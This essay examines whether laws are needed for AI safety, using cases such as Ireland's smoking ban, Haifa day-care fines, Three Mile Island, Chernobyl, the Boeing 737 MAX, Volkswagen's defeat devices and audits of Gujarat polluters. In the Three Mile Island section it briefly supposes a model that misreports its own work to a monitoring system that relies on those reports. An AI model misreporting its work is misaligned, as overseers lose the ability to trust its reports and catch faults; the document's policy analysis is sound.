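Writing for VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson cite smoking bans as an example of laws that changed norms. Ireland's ban, which took effect in March 2004 and covered nearly all indoor workplaces, including pubs, is a good test. For a 2006 study in *Tobacco Control*, Fong, Hyland and colleagues interviewed smokers shortly before the ban and again eight to nine months after it, 769 in Ireland and 416 in the United Kingdom, which had no such law at the time.

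The share of Irish smokers who reported smoking in pubs fell from 98 percent to 5 percent. Although the law inconvenienced smokers most, their support for a total ban rose within a year from 13 percent to 46 percent for pubs, and from 45 percent to 77 percent for restaurants.

The Irish ban was sudden, but it resembles the version of the example with strong enforcement because everyone in a pub can see who is smoking. Outsiders can't see when an AI company skips a safety test. A company that complies can also lose customers to rivals that don't, a risk smokers don't face. The study shows that a law can change what reluctant people think is acceptable, but an AI law would first have to make violations easier to see.

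### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also weaken a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For the first four weeks, they only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then began fining parents 10 shekels for being at least ten minutes late, while the other four made no change.

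Late arrivals at the six centres rose and eventually settled at about twice their original level. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness stayed high. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as something they had bought.

Psychologists and economists call this effect *motivational crowding out*. It could happen in AI. A company might now test its models because its engineers think they should, but once there is a penalty for not testing, it could come to treat the penalty as the price of skipping the tests. The Acemoglu–Jackson model can't capture this, because the people in it have no sense of guilt that a penalty could weaken.

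Supporters of regulation can reply that the day care fine was less than 1 percent of the monthly fee, and that a larger one might have worked. California's maximum of $1 million per violation does look like a price for breaking the law. But a draft bill that members of Congress published in June 2026 would allow up to $1 million for each day of a violation, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A year-long violation could then cost $365 million, which few companies would regard as a routine expense.

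This reply rebuts the claim that all penalties backfire, but it makes a weak first law harder to defend. If a small penalty weakens a norm and repealing the penalty doesn't restore it, a government can't assume that starting small is harmless. The risk depends largely on how strong the moral motive was to begin with, because a penalty has less to displace where competition has already weakened that motive.

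### Setting the wrong standard

Another objection is that nobody yet knows what AI rules should require. Ball points out that many rules applied to models above technical thresholds that lawmakers had chosen before developers began making "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. Some of the most advanced models therefore fell outside the rules. He would rather regulate companies than models, because companies last longer than technical definitions.

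Early mistakes can also persist. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another, and the resulting security weaknesses were never fully fixed. In 1988 a program that a student wrote only to count the machines on the network disrupted 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues use this history to argue for acting early, while a technology is still easy to change. But the same history supports Ball's worry equally well, since a bad early rule may be as hard to remove as a bad early design.

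The usual reply is to make the rules easy to revise. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its level, and Bengio and colleagues want expert agencies with the authority to act quickly. American building codes show that detailed rules can change as engineers learn more. Requiring disclosure is also less likely to lock in a bad standard than prescribing a particular test. But easily revised rules are also easier for companies to weaken.

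Ball's alternative also needs a law. Private bodies would certify developers that chose to join, and those developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Only a government can grant that protection, and in Ball's plan it would also authorise and supervise the private bodies. His disagreement with Bengio and colleagues is mostly about what the law should do. But the least willing developers could decline to join, so his plan would not bind them.

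### Weak rules and false assurance

A weak rule might reassure the public without making anyone safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found serious safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. AI testing carries a similar danger because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. Certifying that a model had passed the required tests could easily make it seem safer than the tests had shown it to be.

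Cigarette labels show how a weak rule can block a better one. From 1966, American law required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking might be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for this line instead of a stronger warning, and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packets. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the weaker federal rules then overrode the states' stronger efforts.

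Supporters of regulation answer that independent checking can fix a weak rule. Bengio and colleagues want outside auditors to have extensive access to models from the start of development. Public disclosure also lets researchers and journalists contradict a company's account. These are good remedies, but they require considerably more than a company's own report, and the cigarette companies got a weak rule because they could keep the stronger one out. The objection is therefore strongest against a law that satisfies the public's demand for action but lets nobody check the results.

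### What "first step" commits its holders to

People who call law a necessary first step are claiming that norms, lawsuits and public pressure can't restrain reckless developers for long unless law supplies a minimum standard and reliable information. They are also conceding that law is insufficient, so they should be willing to explain what comes next. Other measures can still start before the law is ready, and Bengio and colleagues want companies to make voluntary commitments while governments prepare the rules.

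If regulation is a first step, it must also allow stronger rules to follow. The federal draft of June 2026 would raise penalties but preempt state rules on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that it would establish real accountability for the most powerful systems. Someone who wants law as a first step could support such a bill if Congress were likely to strengthen it within the three years, but should oppose it if the federal rule would probably stay the same while the technology changed.

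Supporters of the argument don't claim that everyone will obey, so one case of evasion wouldn't refute it. The claim that law is necessary would be hard to defend if competing companies in another dangerous industry had held even the least careful among them to an expensive safety standard for many years, without legal compulsion or a serious threat of it. The claim that law is a useful start would be weaker if, several years after a rule took effect, reluctant companies behaved as before and nobody had learned anything useful from their reports.

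It would be even worse if companies that had been careful before the law became less careful afterwards, as the parents in Haifa did. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so checking for this will require a record of how much safety work developers did in 2026.

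## The argument that safety depends on culture

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water and partly melted. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. The Kemeny Commission published its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* that October. The commissioners concluded that the equipment, which popular discussion of nuclear power tended to focus on, was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made it worse. They wrote that they were "convinced that regulations alone cannot assure safety".

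### What the rules missed at Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry had a vast body of rules. Plant operators, their suppliers and the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), spent so much effort on compliance that they came to equate it with safety. The commissioners thought that rules this complex could become "a negative factor in nuclear safety".

The rules also focused on the wrong accidents. Regulators and engineers had designed plants to survive the worst possible equipment failures, such as a break in a huge cooling pipe. A large break needs a faster response than people can manage, so machines handle it. Small failures develop slowly, and their outcome depends much more on what the operators do. At Three Mile Island, some pumps stopped, and a valve that had opened to relieve the pressure stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the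 valve had closed. While water escaped through it, they cut back the emergency cooling because they believed the reactor had too much water.

The rules did not require anyone to plan for an accident like the one at Three Mile Island. According to the Kemeny Commission's chapter *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a company applying for a licence had to analyse only accidents with a single cause, and equipment not classed as "safety-related" was exempt from most requirements. The inspectors' manual was so long that many inspectors did not understand what they were supposed to do. The operators' training had met the NRC's standards, but Time's *Energy* reported that the commissioners called those standards "shallow".

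An AI developer could make the same mistake. It might run every required test of whether its model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but overlook two ordinary faults that are dangerous together, such as a model that misreports its own work and a monitoring system that relies on those reports.

The NRC could have replaced its shallow training standards with better ones, and the commissioners wanted a restructured regulator to set strict standards and refuse a licence to any company that couldn't show it was competent. So it doesn't follow that the NRC should have had fewer rules. The commissioners also wanted the industry to set and police its own standards, perhaps through a peer inspection body it had just created. They thought regulation was insufficient, and harmful when it absorbed everyone's attention, but not futile. They had investigated only one accident, and said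 they had not examined the whole industry.

Their complaint about the volume of rules applies unevenly to AI. California's law leaves most of the detail to each developer's own framework, so a developer there is unlikely to be overwhelmed by rules, but it could still mistake following its framework for being safe.

### How safety culture got its name

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. Later that year a group of experts advising the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term *safety culture* in a report on the accident. The group's *Safety Culture*, published by the IAEA in 1991, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety issues receive "as an overriding priority" the attention their significance warrants.

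The advisers described a framework that managers create and how staff respond to it. Managers should not, for example, base rewards on output alone or punish errors so harshly that people hide them. The advisers suggested judging staff by whether they follow a procedure even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop to think when something unforeseen happens.

The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) later described three stages. At the first, an organisation sees safety as something governments and regulators impose on it. At the second, good safety performance becomes one of its own goals, and at the third it assumes it can always do better. Organisations can show signs of all three at once.

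The advisers who invented the nuclear industry's idea of safety culture did not mean it to replace law, so citing it as an alternative to regulation goes against their intentions. They placed legislation at the top of their scheme, as the level "at which the national basis for Safety Culture is set", and wanted regulators to have enough staff, money and power to work without interference.

The idea's history also gives some reason for caution. In 1986 the advisers relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear professionals endorsed its emphasis on human error while they were trying to reassure the public that such an accident couldn't happen in their own countries. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers revised this account. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For instance, the chief engineer had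 approved disabling the emergency cooling system, and no rule banned running the reactor continuously at low power. The reactor's design also fell well short of Soviet standards. Its control rods, which were supposed to shut it down, could briefly increase the reaction as they went in. Staff at another plant had discovered this in 1983, but nobody had corrected it.

The advisers still thought that the operators had acted badly and still concluded that the accident had "flowed from deficient safety culture", which now included the culture of the designers and regulators. All these failures may have had a common cause. But the advisers kept their diagnosis despite such a large change in the facts, so it might fit almost any accident.

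### Companies that don't care

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 paper, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*. He argues that when people in a company don't care about safety, most safety measures become formalities. Such a company avoids regulation or makes it useless, as fraudulent companies do with financial audits and some carmakers did with emissions tests. The same audits and standards help people who do care about safety.

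This might be true of AI because an auditor usually depends on the developer for documents, interviews and access to the model. A developer that only wants to pass will produce its most reassuring results, while one that wants to find problems will show the auditor the result that worried its engineers. The two companies could therefore learn very different amounts from identical audits.

Manheim doubts that AI companies have the conditions in which a safety culture normally grows. People in the field disagree about what the risks are and are rarely exposed to them. A pilot who neglects safety may die in a crash, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on someone else. Other industries build their safety cultures around routines such as checklists and drills. These work because the dangers, such as those of a take-off, are much the same every time, but most AI risks are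 too unfamiliar for such routines.

He adds that the AI field inherited its habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from startups, which value speed. In his view, AI companies don't put safety ahead of profit as airlines and nuclear operators do, and they don't hire with safety in mind. The companies would dispute this criticism and could point to their safety frameworks, though a company can write one without caring much about its contents.

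Some of these conditions could change. Accidents would make the risks less abstract, and Manheim suggests that red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, could become one of the missing routines. But his argument gives little support to the idea that norms could largely replace law. A company careless enough to defeat an audit is unlikely to respect a norm more. Manheim himself thinks audits could help make a company's carelessness common knowledge, which would let others put pressure on it.

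The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* that company leaders usually try to change culture the wrong way. Educational campaigns aimed at "hearts and minds" seldom work, he says, because a company's culture comes from its structure. Suppose an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw reports to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. A separate reporting line to the board might help that engineer, but a lecture on safety won't do much.

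The Kemeny commissioners had similarly recommended that every nuclear operator have a safety group that reported to senior management. A legislature can require this kind of structure. California already requires large developers to pass employees' warnings to their directors every quarter. If Hopkins is right, such a rule may do more for a company's culture than an appeal to its values, so law and culture are not entirely separate choices.

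### Refusing the work

Even a careless company needs skilled people, who might refuse certain work no matter who employs them. Biologists did this in the 1970s. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend two kinds of gene-splicing experiment until someone had assessed the dangers.

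Researchers seem to have complied, although no law required it. A biologist who ignored the letter would have had to face colleagues who had stopped their own experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that were binding on the research it funded. The norm was easy to follow because the pause was short and commercial gene-splicing barely existed.

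In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google let its contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. But other contractors continued the work for the Pentagon, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

Much of the difference is numerical. If 1,000 people in the world have the skills for a project that needs 50 of them, the project can go ahead unless more than 95 percent refuse. Much lower rates of refusal can slow the project down or make it more expensive, but to stop it, nearly everyone has to follow the norm, including people in other countries.

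AI engineers also don't need a licence to work. A doctor who violates medical ethics can lose the right to practise, which makes the profession's norms much more forceful. But the state grants that right, so the strictest professional norms also depend partly on law.

### The nuclear taboo

The best evidence that a norm can restrain bitter rivals comes from nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, although several nuclear-armed countries have fought enemies that had none. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition helps explain this. On her account, people came to see nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons. Leaders who considered using them then had to take into account outrage at home and abroad, and later leaders hardly considered using them at all. American officials disliked this change in attitude,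 and in 1953 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, argued that the taboo would have to be destroyed.

The obvious alternative explanation is deterrence: each side held back because it feared retaliation. Deterrence explains restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union well. It explains American restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons less well, but the United States had other reasons for restraint in each of those wars.

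| War | Could the enemy retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Other reasons for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | No, though the Soviet Union had some | Few suitable targets; a wish to keep the bombs for a war in Europe |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | No, though China and the Soviet Union could | Dispersed enemy forces; fear of drawing in China |
| Iraq, 1991 | No, and no ally was likely to do it for Iraq | Conventional forces were enough to win |

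Deterrence explains least in the case of Iraq, but nuclear weapons would also have been least useful there. Other scholars, including T. V. Paul, put more weight on countries' fear of setting a precedent that might later hurt them. That is still a norm of sorts, though it rests more on self-interest than on horror.

The public is also less firmly opposed to using nuclear weapons than the word "taboo" suggests. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. A majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians if the alternative was a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Survey respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, and presidents are accountable to advisers and allies. But if a norm restrained American leaders, officials and diplomats may have held it more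 than voters did.

The nuclear taboo and deterrence probably both mattered, and no historical case separates them cleanly. For AI, the more important point is that the taboo covers an act that is easy to recognise. Everyone knows what a nuclear attack is and would know within hours who had been attacked. Skipping a week of safety tests is a matter of degree, and outsiders might never find out. The taboo also did not stop the race to build the weapons, and the world had around 70,000 of them by the mid-1980s. A taboo in AI would have a better chance if it forbade a single, recognisable act, such as giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, than if it forbade carelessness in general.

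### Changing the rivalry itself

Some people draw a more radical conclusion from the arms race. They say that if rivalry destroys every rule, the values behind the rivalry have to change. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein made this argument in a 1955 manifesto with nine other scientists and thinkers. They thought an agreement to give up hydrogen bombs would be worth having because it would reduce tension, but they didn't expect it to survive a war, since both sides would start building the bombs as soon as fighting broke out. They concluded that people had to learn to think of themselves as members of one species and give up war altogether.

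Applied to AI, the argument is that companies and countries will keep evading safety rules as long as they see one another's success as their own defeat. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race represents this attitude as enmity, *e*. The limit on the leader's precautions is Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, so it can take full precautions once *e* is no greater than Δ. A closer race therefore requires a more complete change of values. With a lead of 0.2, enmity has to fall to 0.2 or below, while with a lead of 0.05 it has to fall to 0.05 or below, which is close to not caring who wins.

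The model gives every team the same level of enmity, but the follower's enmity is what limits the leader, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A leader with no ill will towards anyone still can't go beyond Δ/*e* without losing its place to a hostile rival. So a change of values, like a law, has to reach the least willing competitor. But nobody can impose new values on a company that objects, as a legislature can impose a rule.

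Even a partial change would help, because each reduction in enmity lets the leader be somewhat more careful. Russell and Einstein's proposal also included a role for law. They expected the abolition of war to require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", which suggests that they meant the new way of thinking to make stronger common rules acceptable.

### Defining and measuring culture

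The main objections to relying on culture are that nobody agrees on what it is, that it's difficult to measure and that any company can claim to have it. Silbey, in *Talking about safety and culture*, counted more than 2,250 articles that mentioned safety culture between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before. Yet RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, says in *What is safety culture?* that there is still no universal definition. The definitions it lists include "the way we do things around here", under which a reckless company has a bad safety culture, and "a safety ethic", under which it has none.

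Vagueness about culture also affects who gets blamed. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey distinguishes three ideas of culture in talk about safety: an attitude that causes accidents, something managers can engineer, and something that emerges unpredictably from what people do together. She criticises the first two, and argues that such talk tends to blame the lowest-status workers while ignoring differences in power. The first verdict on Chernobyl blamed the operators. An AI company could likewise blame an engineer for missing a warning sign when its executives had set a launch date that left no time to look for one.

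Bisbey and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Culture*, describe a disjointed literature that offers only a limited understanding of how a safety culture develops, lasts and influences outcomes. Culture may still be important, but someone who proposes to rely on it for protection against a catastrophe can't say with much confidence how well it would work.

Britain's workplace safety regulator suggests that companies start by measuring their existing culture, for example with a staff questionnaire, and warns that changing it can take several years (HSE's *Why is organisational culture important?*). AI developers release new models much more often than that. Employees who fear for their jobs may also give reassuring answers to a questionnaire. Counting reported problems can be just as misleading, because a company whose staff report 40 problems a year may be safer than one whose staff report two,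 if staff at the second have learned to keep quiet.

In 1991, the IAEA's advisers predicted that everyone in the nuclear industry would respond to a description of good safety culture by saying "But this is what we do already". So they proposed looking for visible signs of people's attitudes to safety, such as how many repairs were waiting and how long safety systems had been out of service. For an AI company, the equivalents might be how long a reported flaw goes unfixed and how often a safety concern has delayed a release. Outsiders can check such figures only if the company discloses them, and a company with a bad record has little reason to do so unless the law requires it.

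## What captured and evaded rules achieved in other industries

Companies in older industries have weakened and evaded safety rules for decades, so there is some evidence about how much such rules still achieve. A government deciding whether to regulate AI has to compare flawed rules with no rules at all. Scandals provide little evidence for that comparison, since nearly any flawed rule looks bad compared with what it was meant to achieve.

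### Boeing employees as inspectors

In December 2010 the European aircraft maker Airbus launched the A320neo, with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Its American rival, Boeing, had been considering an entirely new small aircraft. The following spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing decided to fit new engines to its existing 737 instead, at an estimated cost of $3 billion rather than $10 billion for a new design. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

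The new engines were larger and sat in a different place, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

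The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The agency leaves much of its checking to "authorized representatives", manufacturer employees permitted to act on its behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how this arrangement failed.

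In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a representative agreed. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still vulnerable to such a failure.

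The representatives were under pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing had cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics to save money. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 43 percent thought the agency delegated too much to industry. FAA managers had also overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787.

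Staff of one political party wrote this account, but they took much of it from Boeing's emails and surveys. Some of what went wrong was legal, which is their most awkward finding for supporters of regulation. No rule required Boeing to share the simulator result, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations.

This doesn't mean passengers would have been safer without certification. Airbus would have put the same pressure on Boeing. The rules also still had some force, since Boeing played down MCAS because it expected the FAA to impose more requirements on a new system. And flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, though better technology and training presumably explain some of that improvement.

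The certificate gave airlines and pilots unwarranted confidence. Pilots did not know MCAS existed, because the FAA had let Boeing remove it from their manual. The officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had just made the software more powerful.

After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. By 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, more than twice the $7 billion it had hoped to save by not designing a new plane. A loss that large should deter any company that foresees it, but Boeing's managers apparently didn't. Lawsuits and lost customers likewise can't deter AI developers who don't foresee them.

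### Cars that did better in the laboratory

Volkswagen deceived its regulators more directly. It equipped about 11 million diesel cars with a *defeat device*, software that recognises an official emissions test and runs the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust while driving. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year, and confessed in September 2015 only after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next diesel models.

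Few companies cheat so blatantly, but carmakers generally learned to get better emissions results in the laboratory than on the road. European law limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 130 grams per kilometre by 2015 and 95 by 2021, and a laboratory test determined each model's official figure. Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared the official figures with drivers' fuel use, recorded by the Dutch company Travelcard, in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*

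Reynaert told the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases that the gap between official and real fuel consumption was about 10 percent in 2004, which is normal, and later reached about 40 percent. For cars of the 2014 model year it averaged more than 50 percent, according to the Cato Institute's summary of the research. Suppose a car's official consumption fell from 7 to 5 litres per 100 kilometres while the gap grew from 10 to 40 percent. Real consumption would have fallen only from 7.7 to 7 litres, so 1.3 of the 2 litres of official improvement, or 65 percent, would be false. Reynaert and Sallee judged roughly the same share of the official gains false across the market.

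The gap grew by similar amounts at all the manufacturers, as one would expect if competition spread the evasion. A company that met the limit honestly would have had to pay for better engines while its rivals only prepared their cars for the test. Reynaert notes in a presentation of his research that governments also tied taxes and subsidies to emissions, so an honestly rated car could cost its buyer more in tax. But the figures can't show that one company copied another, because each may have found the weaknesses in the test on its own.

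Customers had little reason to object. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers usually gained from the gaming even when it fooled them, because it cost carmakers less than real improvements and they passed on some of the saving in lower prices. The losers were the people whom climate change will harm, who had no part in the sale. AI customers may likewise prefer a careless company, rather than punish it, if skipping safety work makes its model cheaper and the danger falls mostly on others.

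Contact between rivals didn't produce better norms either. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The companies shared an expectation about one another's conduct, but it protected their profits and harmed the public.

Even so, about a third of the official improvement in fuel use was real. The rule may not have caused all of it, since expensive fuel also encourages people to buy efficient cars, but without the rule cars might have become heavier and used more. The European Union was also able to repair the rule. It began replacing the laboratory test with a more realistic one in 2017, and since 2021 new cars have had to record the fuel they burn. In 2024 the Commission reported that new petrol and diesel cars used about a fifth more fuel than their official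 figures implied. The gap was still large, but the official figures had become much more accurate.

### Two examiners at the same bank

The Boeing and Volkswagen cases show that rules failed, but not what a firmer regulator would have achieved. American banking allows a better comparison because state and federal examiners take turns examining state-chartered banks, on a 12-month or 18-month cycle. Both apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest).

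Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners. The fixed schedule sends both to the same banks, which largely rules out the possibility that federal examiners gave harsher ratings because they visited more troubled banks. The study covered 1996 to 2010 and included banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, said the results also held when they included banks with worse ratings.

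Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital as a cushion against losses, and earned lower returns. In a 2013 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks with unusually lenient state examiners were more likely to get into severe trouble later. The leniency would have delayed the warning even if it did not cause the trouble.

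The reason for the leniency is less clear. In the first version, from 2012, the researchers thought industry capture could explain some of it. A year later, they attributed it to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the theory that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. A regulator who lets a struggling bank keep lending to local businesses may believe this serves the public.

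The study had no unsupervised banks, so it can't measure the value of bank supervision as a whole. But it is evidence against the claim that regulation is futile. If banks could always evade the rules, changing examiners would not affect their accounts.

### Random inspections in California

The effect of workplace inspections is similarly hard to measure. Inspectors often go where someone has been hurt or has complained, so the workplaces they visit differ from the rest. Comparing the two groups "can produce highly inaccurate results", in the words of *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), even if researchers adjust for the differences they can see.

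California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that weren't chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers, as Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or business survival, though a sample of this size can't rule out a small one.

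The workplaces that escaped inspection were still subject to the law, so the study measured what an inspection adds to a law and provides little evidence about workplaces with no law. If employers also took more care in case an inspector came, the law and its inspectors together prevented more injuries than the study could detect.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial by Levine and his colleagues, of a federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. In results published in 2023, each inspection again prevented about 9 percent of injuries, this time counting serious injuries over the following five years, so the California result is unlikely to be a fluke.

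### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Government inspectors are expensive, so many laws make companies hire private auditors instead. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, their trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, with 233 in the new system and the rest in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was fixed in advance and high enough to cover the cost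 of the measurements. Independent engineers later repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

In the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent, according to 3ie. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, a reduction of that size would make a plant in the middle of the ranking cleaner than about 58 percent of plants. This improvement is modest, but it required no change in the legal limits.

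The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central payment or the repeated readings. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the state regulator had also helped with the study from the start. A less willing regulator might have ignored the more truthful reports, leaving the plants little reason to clean up.

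David Manheim's claim that audits become a formality in companies that don't care fairly described the old system in Gujarat. The researchers made false reports less profitable for auditors, and the managers' conduct improved even though the researchers had not tried to make them care more about pollution.

### How often governments race to lower standards

In all these cases, companies responded to rules that governments had already set. Governments might also lower their rules to attract companies. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) explains that such a race requires companies to move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments to design their rules with those moves in mind. The paper reviews research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance, and finds that both conditions held only in rare circumstances.

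Lamoreaux recalls in *Antitrust Regulation* that regulatory races proved surprisingly rare. The most famous example is New Jersey, which began competing in 1889 to attract corporations with permissive company law, but she now considers even that story overstated. One likely reason races are rare is that a factory needs workers, suppliers and customers nearby, so moving it to escape a rule would often cost more than obeying.

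The danger grows when firms can easily switch regulators, as in finance, where a bank can do so without relocating any employees. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes banks that choose their market or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator. It also describes two federal agencies that exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s.

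AI development is closer to banking than to manufacturing in this respect, because a developer can rent computing power abroad. Governments also openly treat AI as a contest between nations, so both conditions for a race are more likely to hold than in most industries. Although the review is good evidence that races are not inevitable, it gives little reason to expect that AI will avoid one.

### What would prove capture

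The House committee's staff blamed the 737 MAX crashes partly on regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss think people make this accusation too easily, and they set three requirements for proving it. First, the accuser must defend an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute. Second, they must show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Third, they must show that the industry intended this shift and that its actions explain an appreciable part of it.

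Proving that an industry captured its regulator takes more than showing that the industry had a motive or ended up better off. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that regulated railways. He expected the regulator to adopt the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by an interested party. Stigler's theory has a similar weakness, because he thought one could infer the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it.

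By this standard, the strongest evidence of capture at the FAA is that its managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The handling of MCAS is a less clear case, because Boeing kept important facts from the FAA, and a company has no need to hide things from a regulator that already serves it. Volkswagen likewise evaded its regulators rather than capturing them. The leniency of state bank examiners does not meet the third requirement, since Agarwal and colleagues traced it to concern for the local economy and a lack of resources, neither of which banks intentionally brought about.

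A regulator that companies deceive needs more information and stronger powers to inspect, but giving more power to a captured regulator may achieve nothing until someone changes who runs it and whom they answer to.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. *Weak capture* makes a regulation less useful than it could be, but still leaves the public better off than having no regulation. *Strong capture* leaves the public worse off than having none. In their book's conclusion, they write that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common. The book consists largely of American case studies, so this is an informed judgement rather than a count. If they are right, capture usually makes regulation insufficient rather than futile or harmful.

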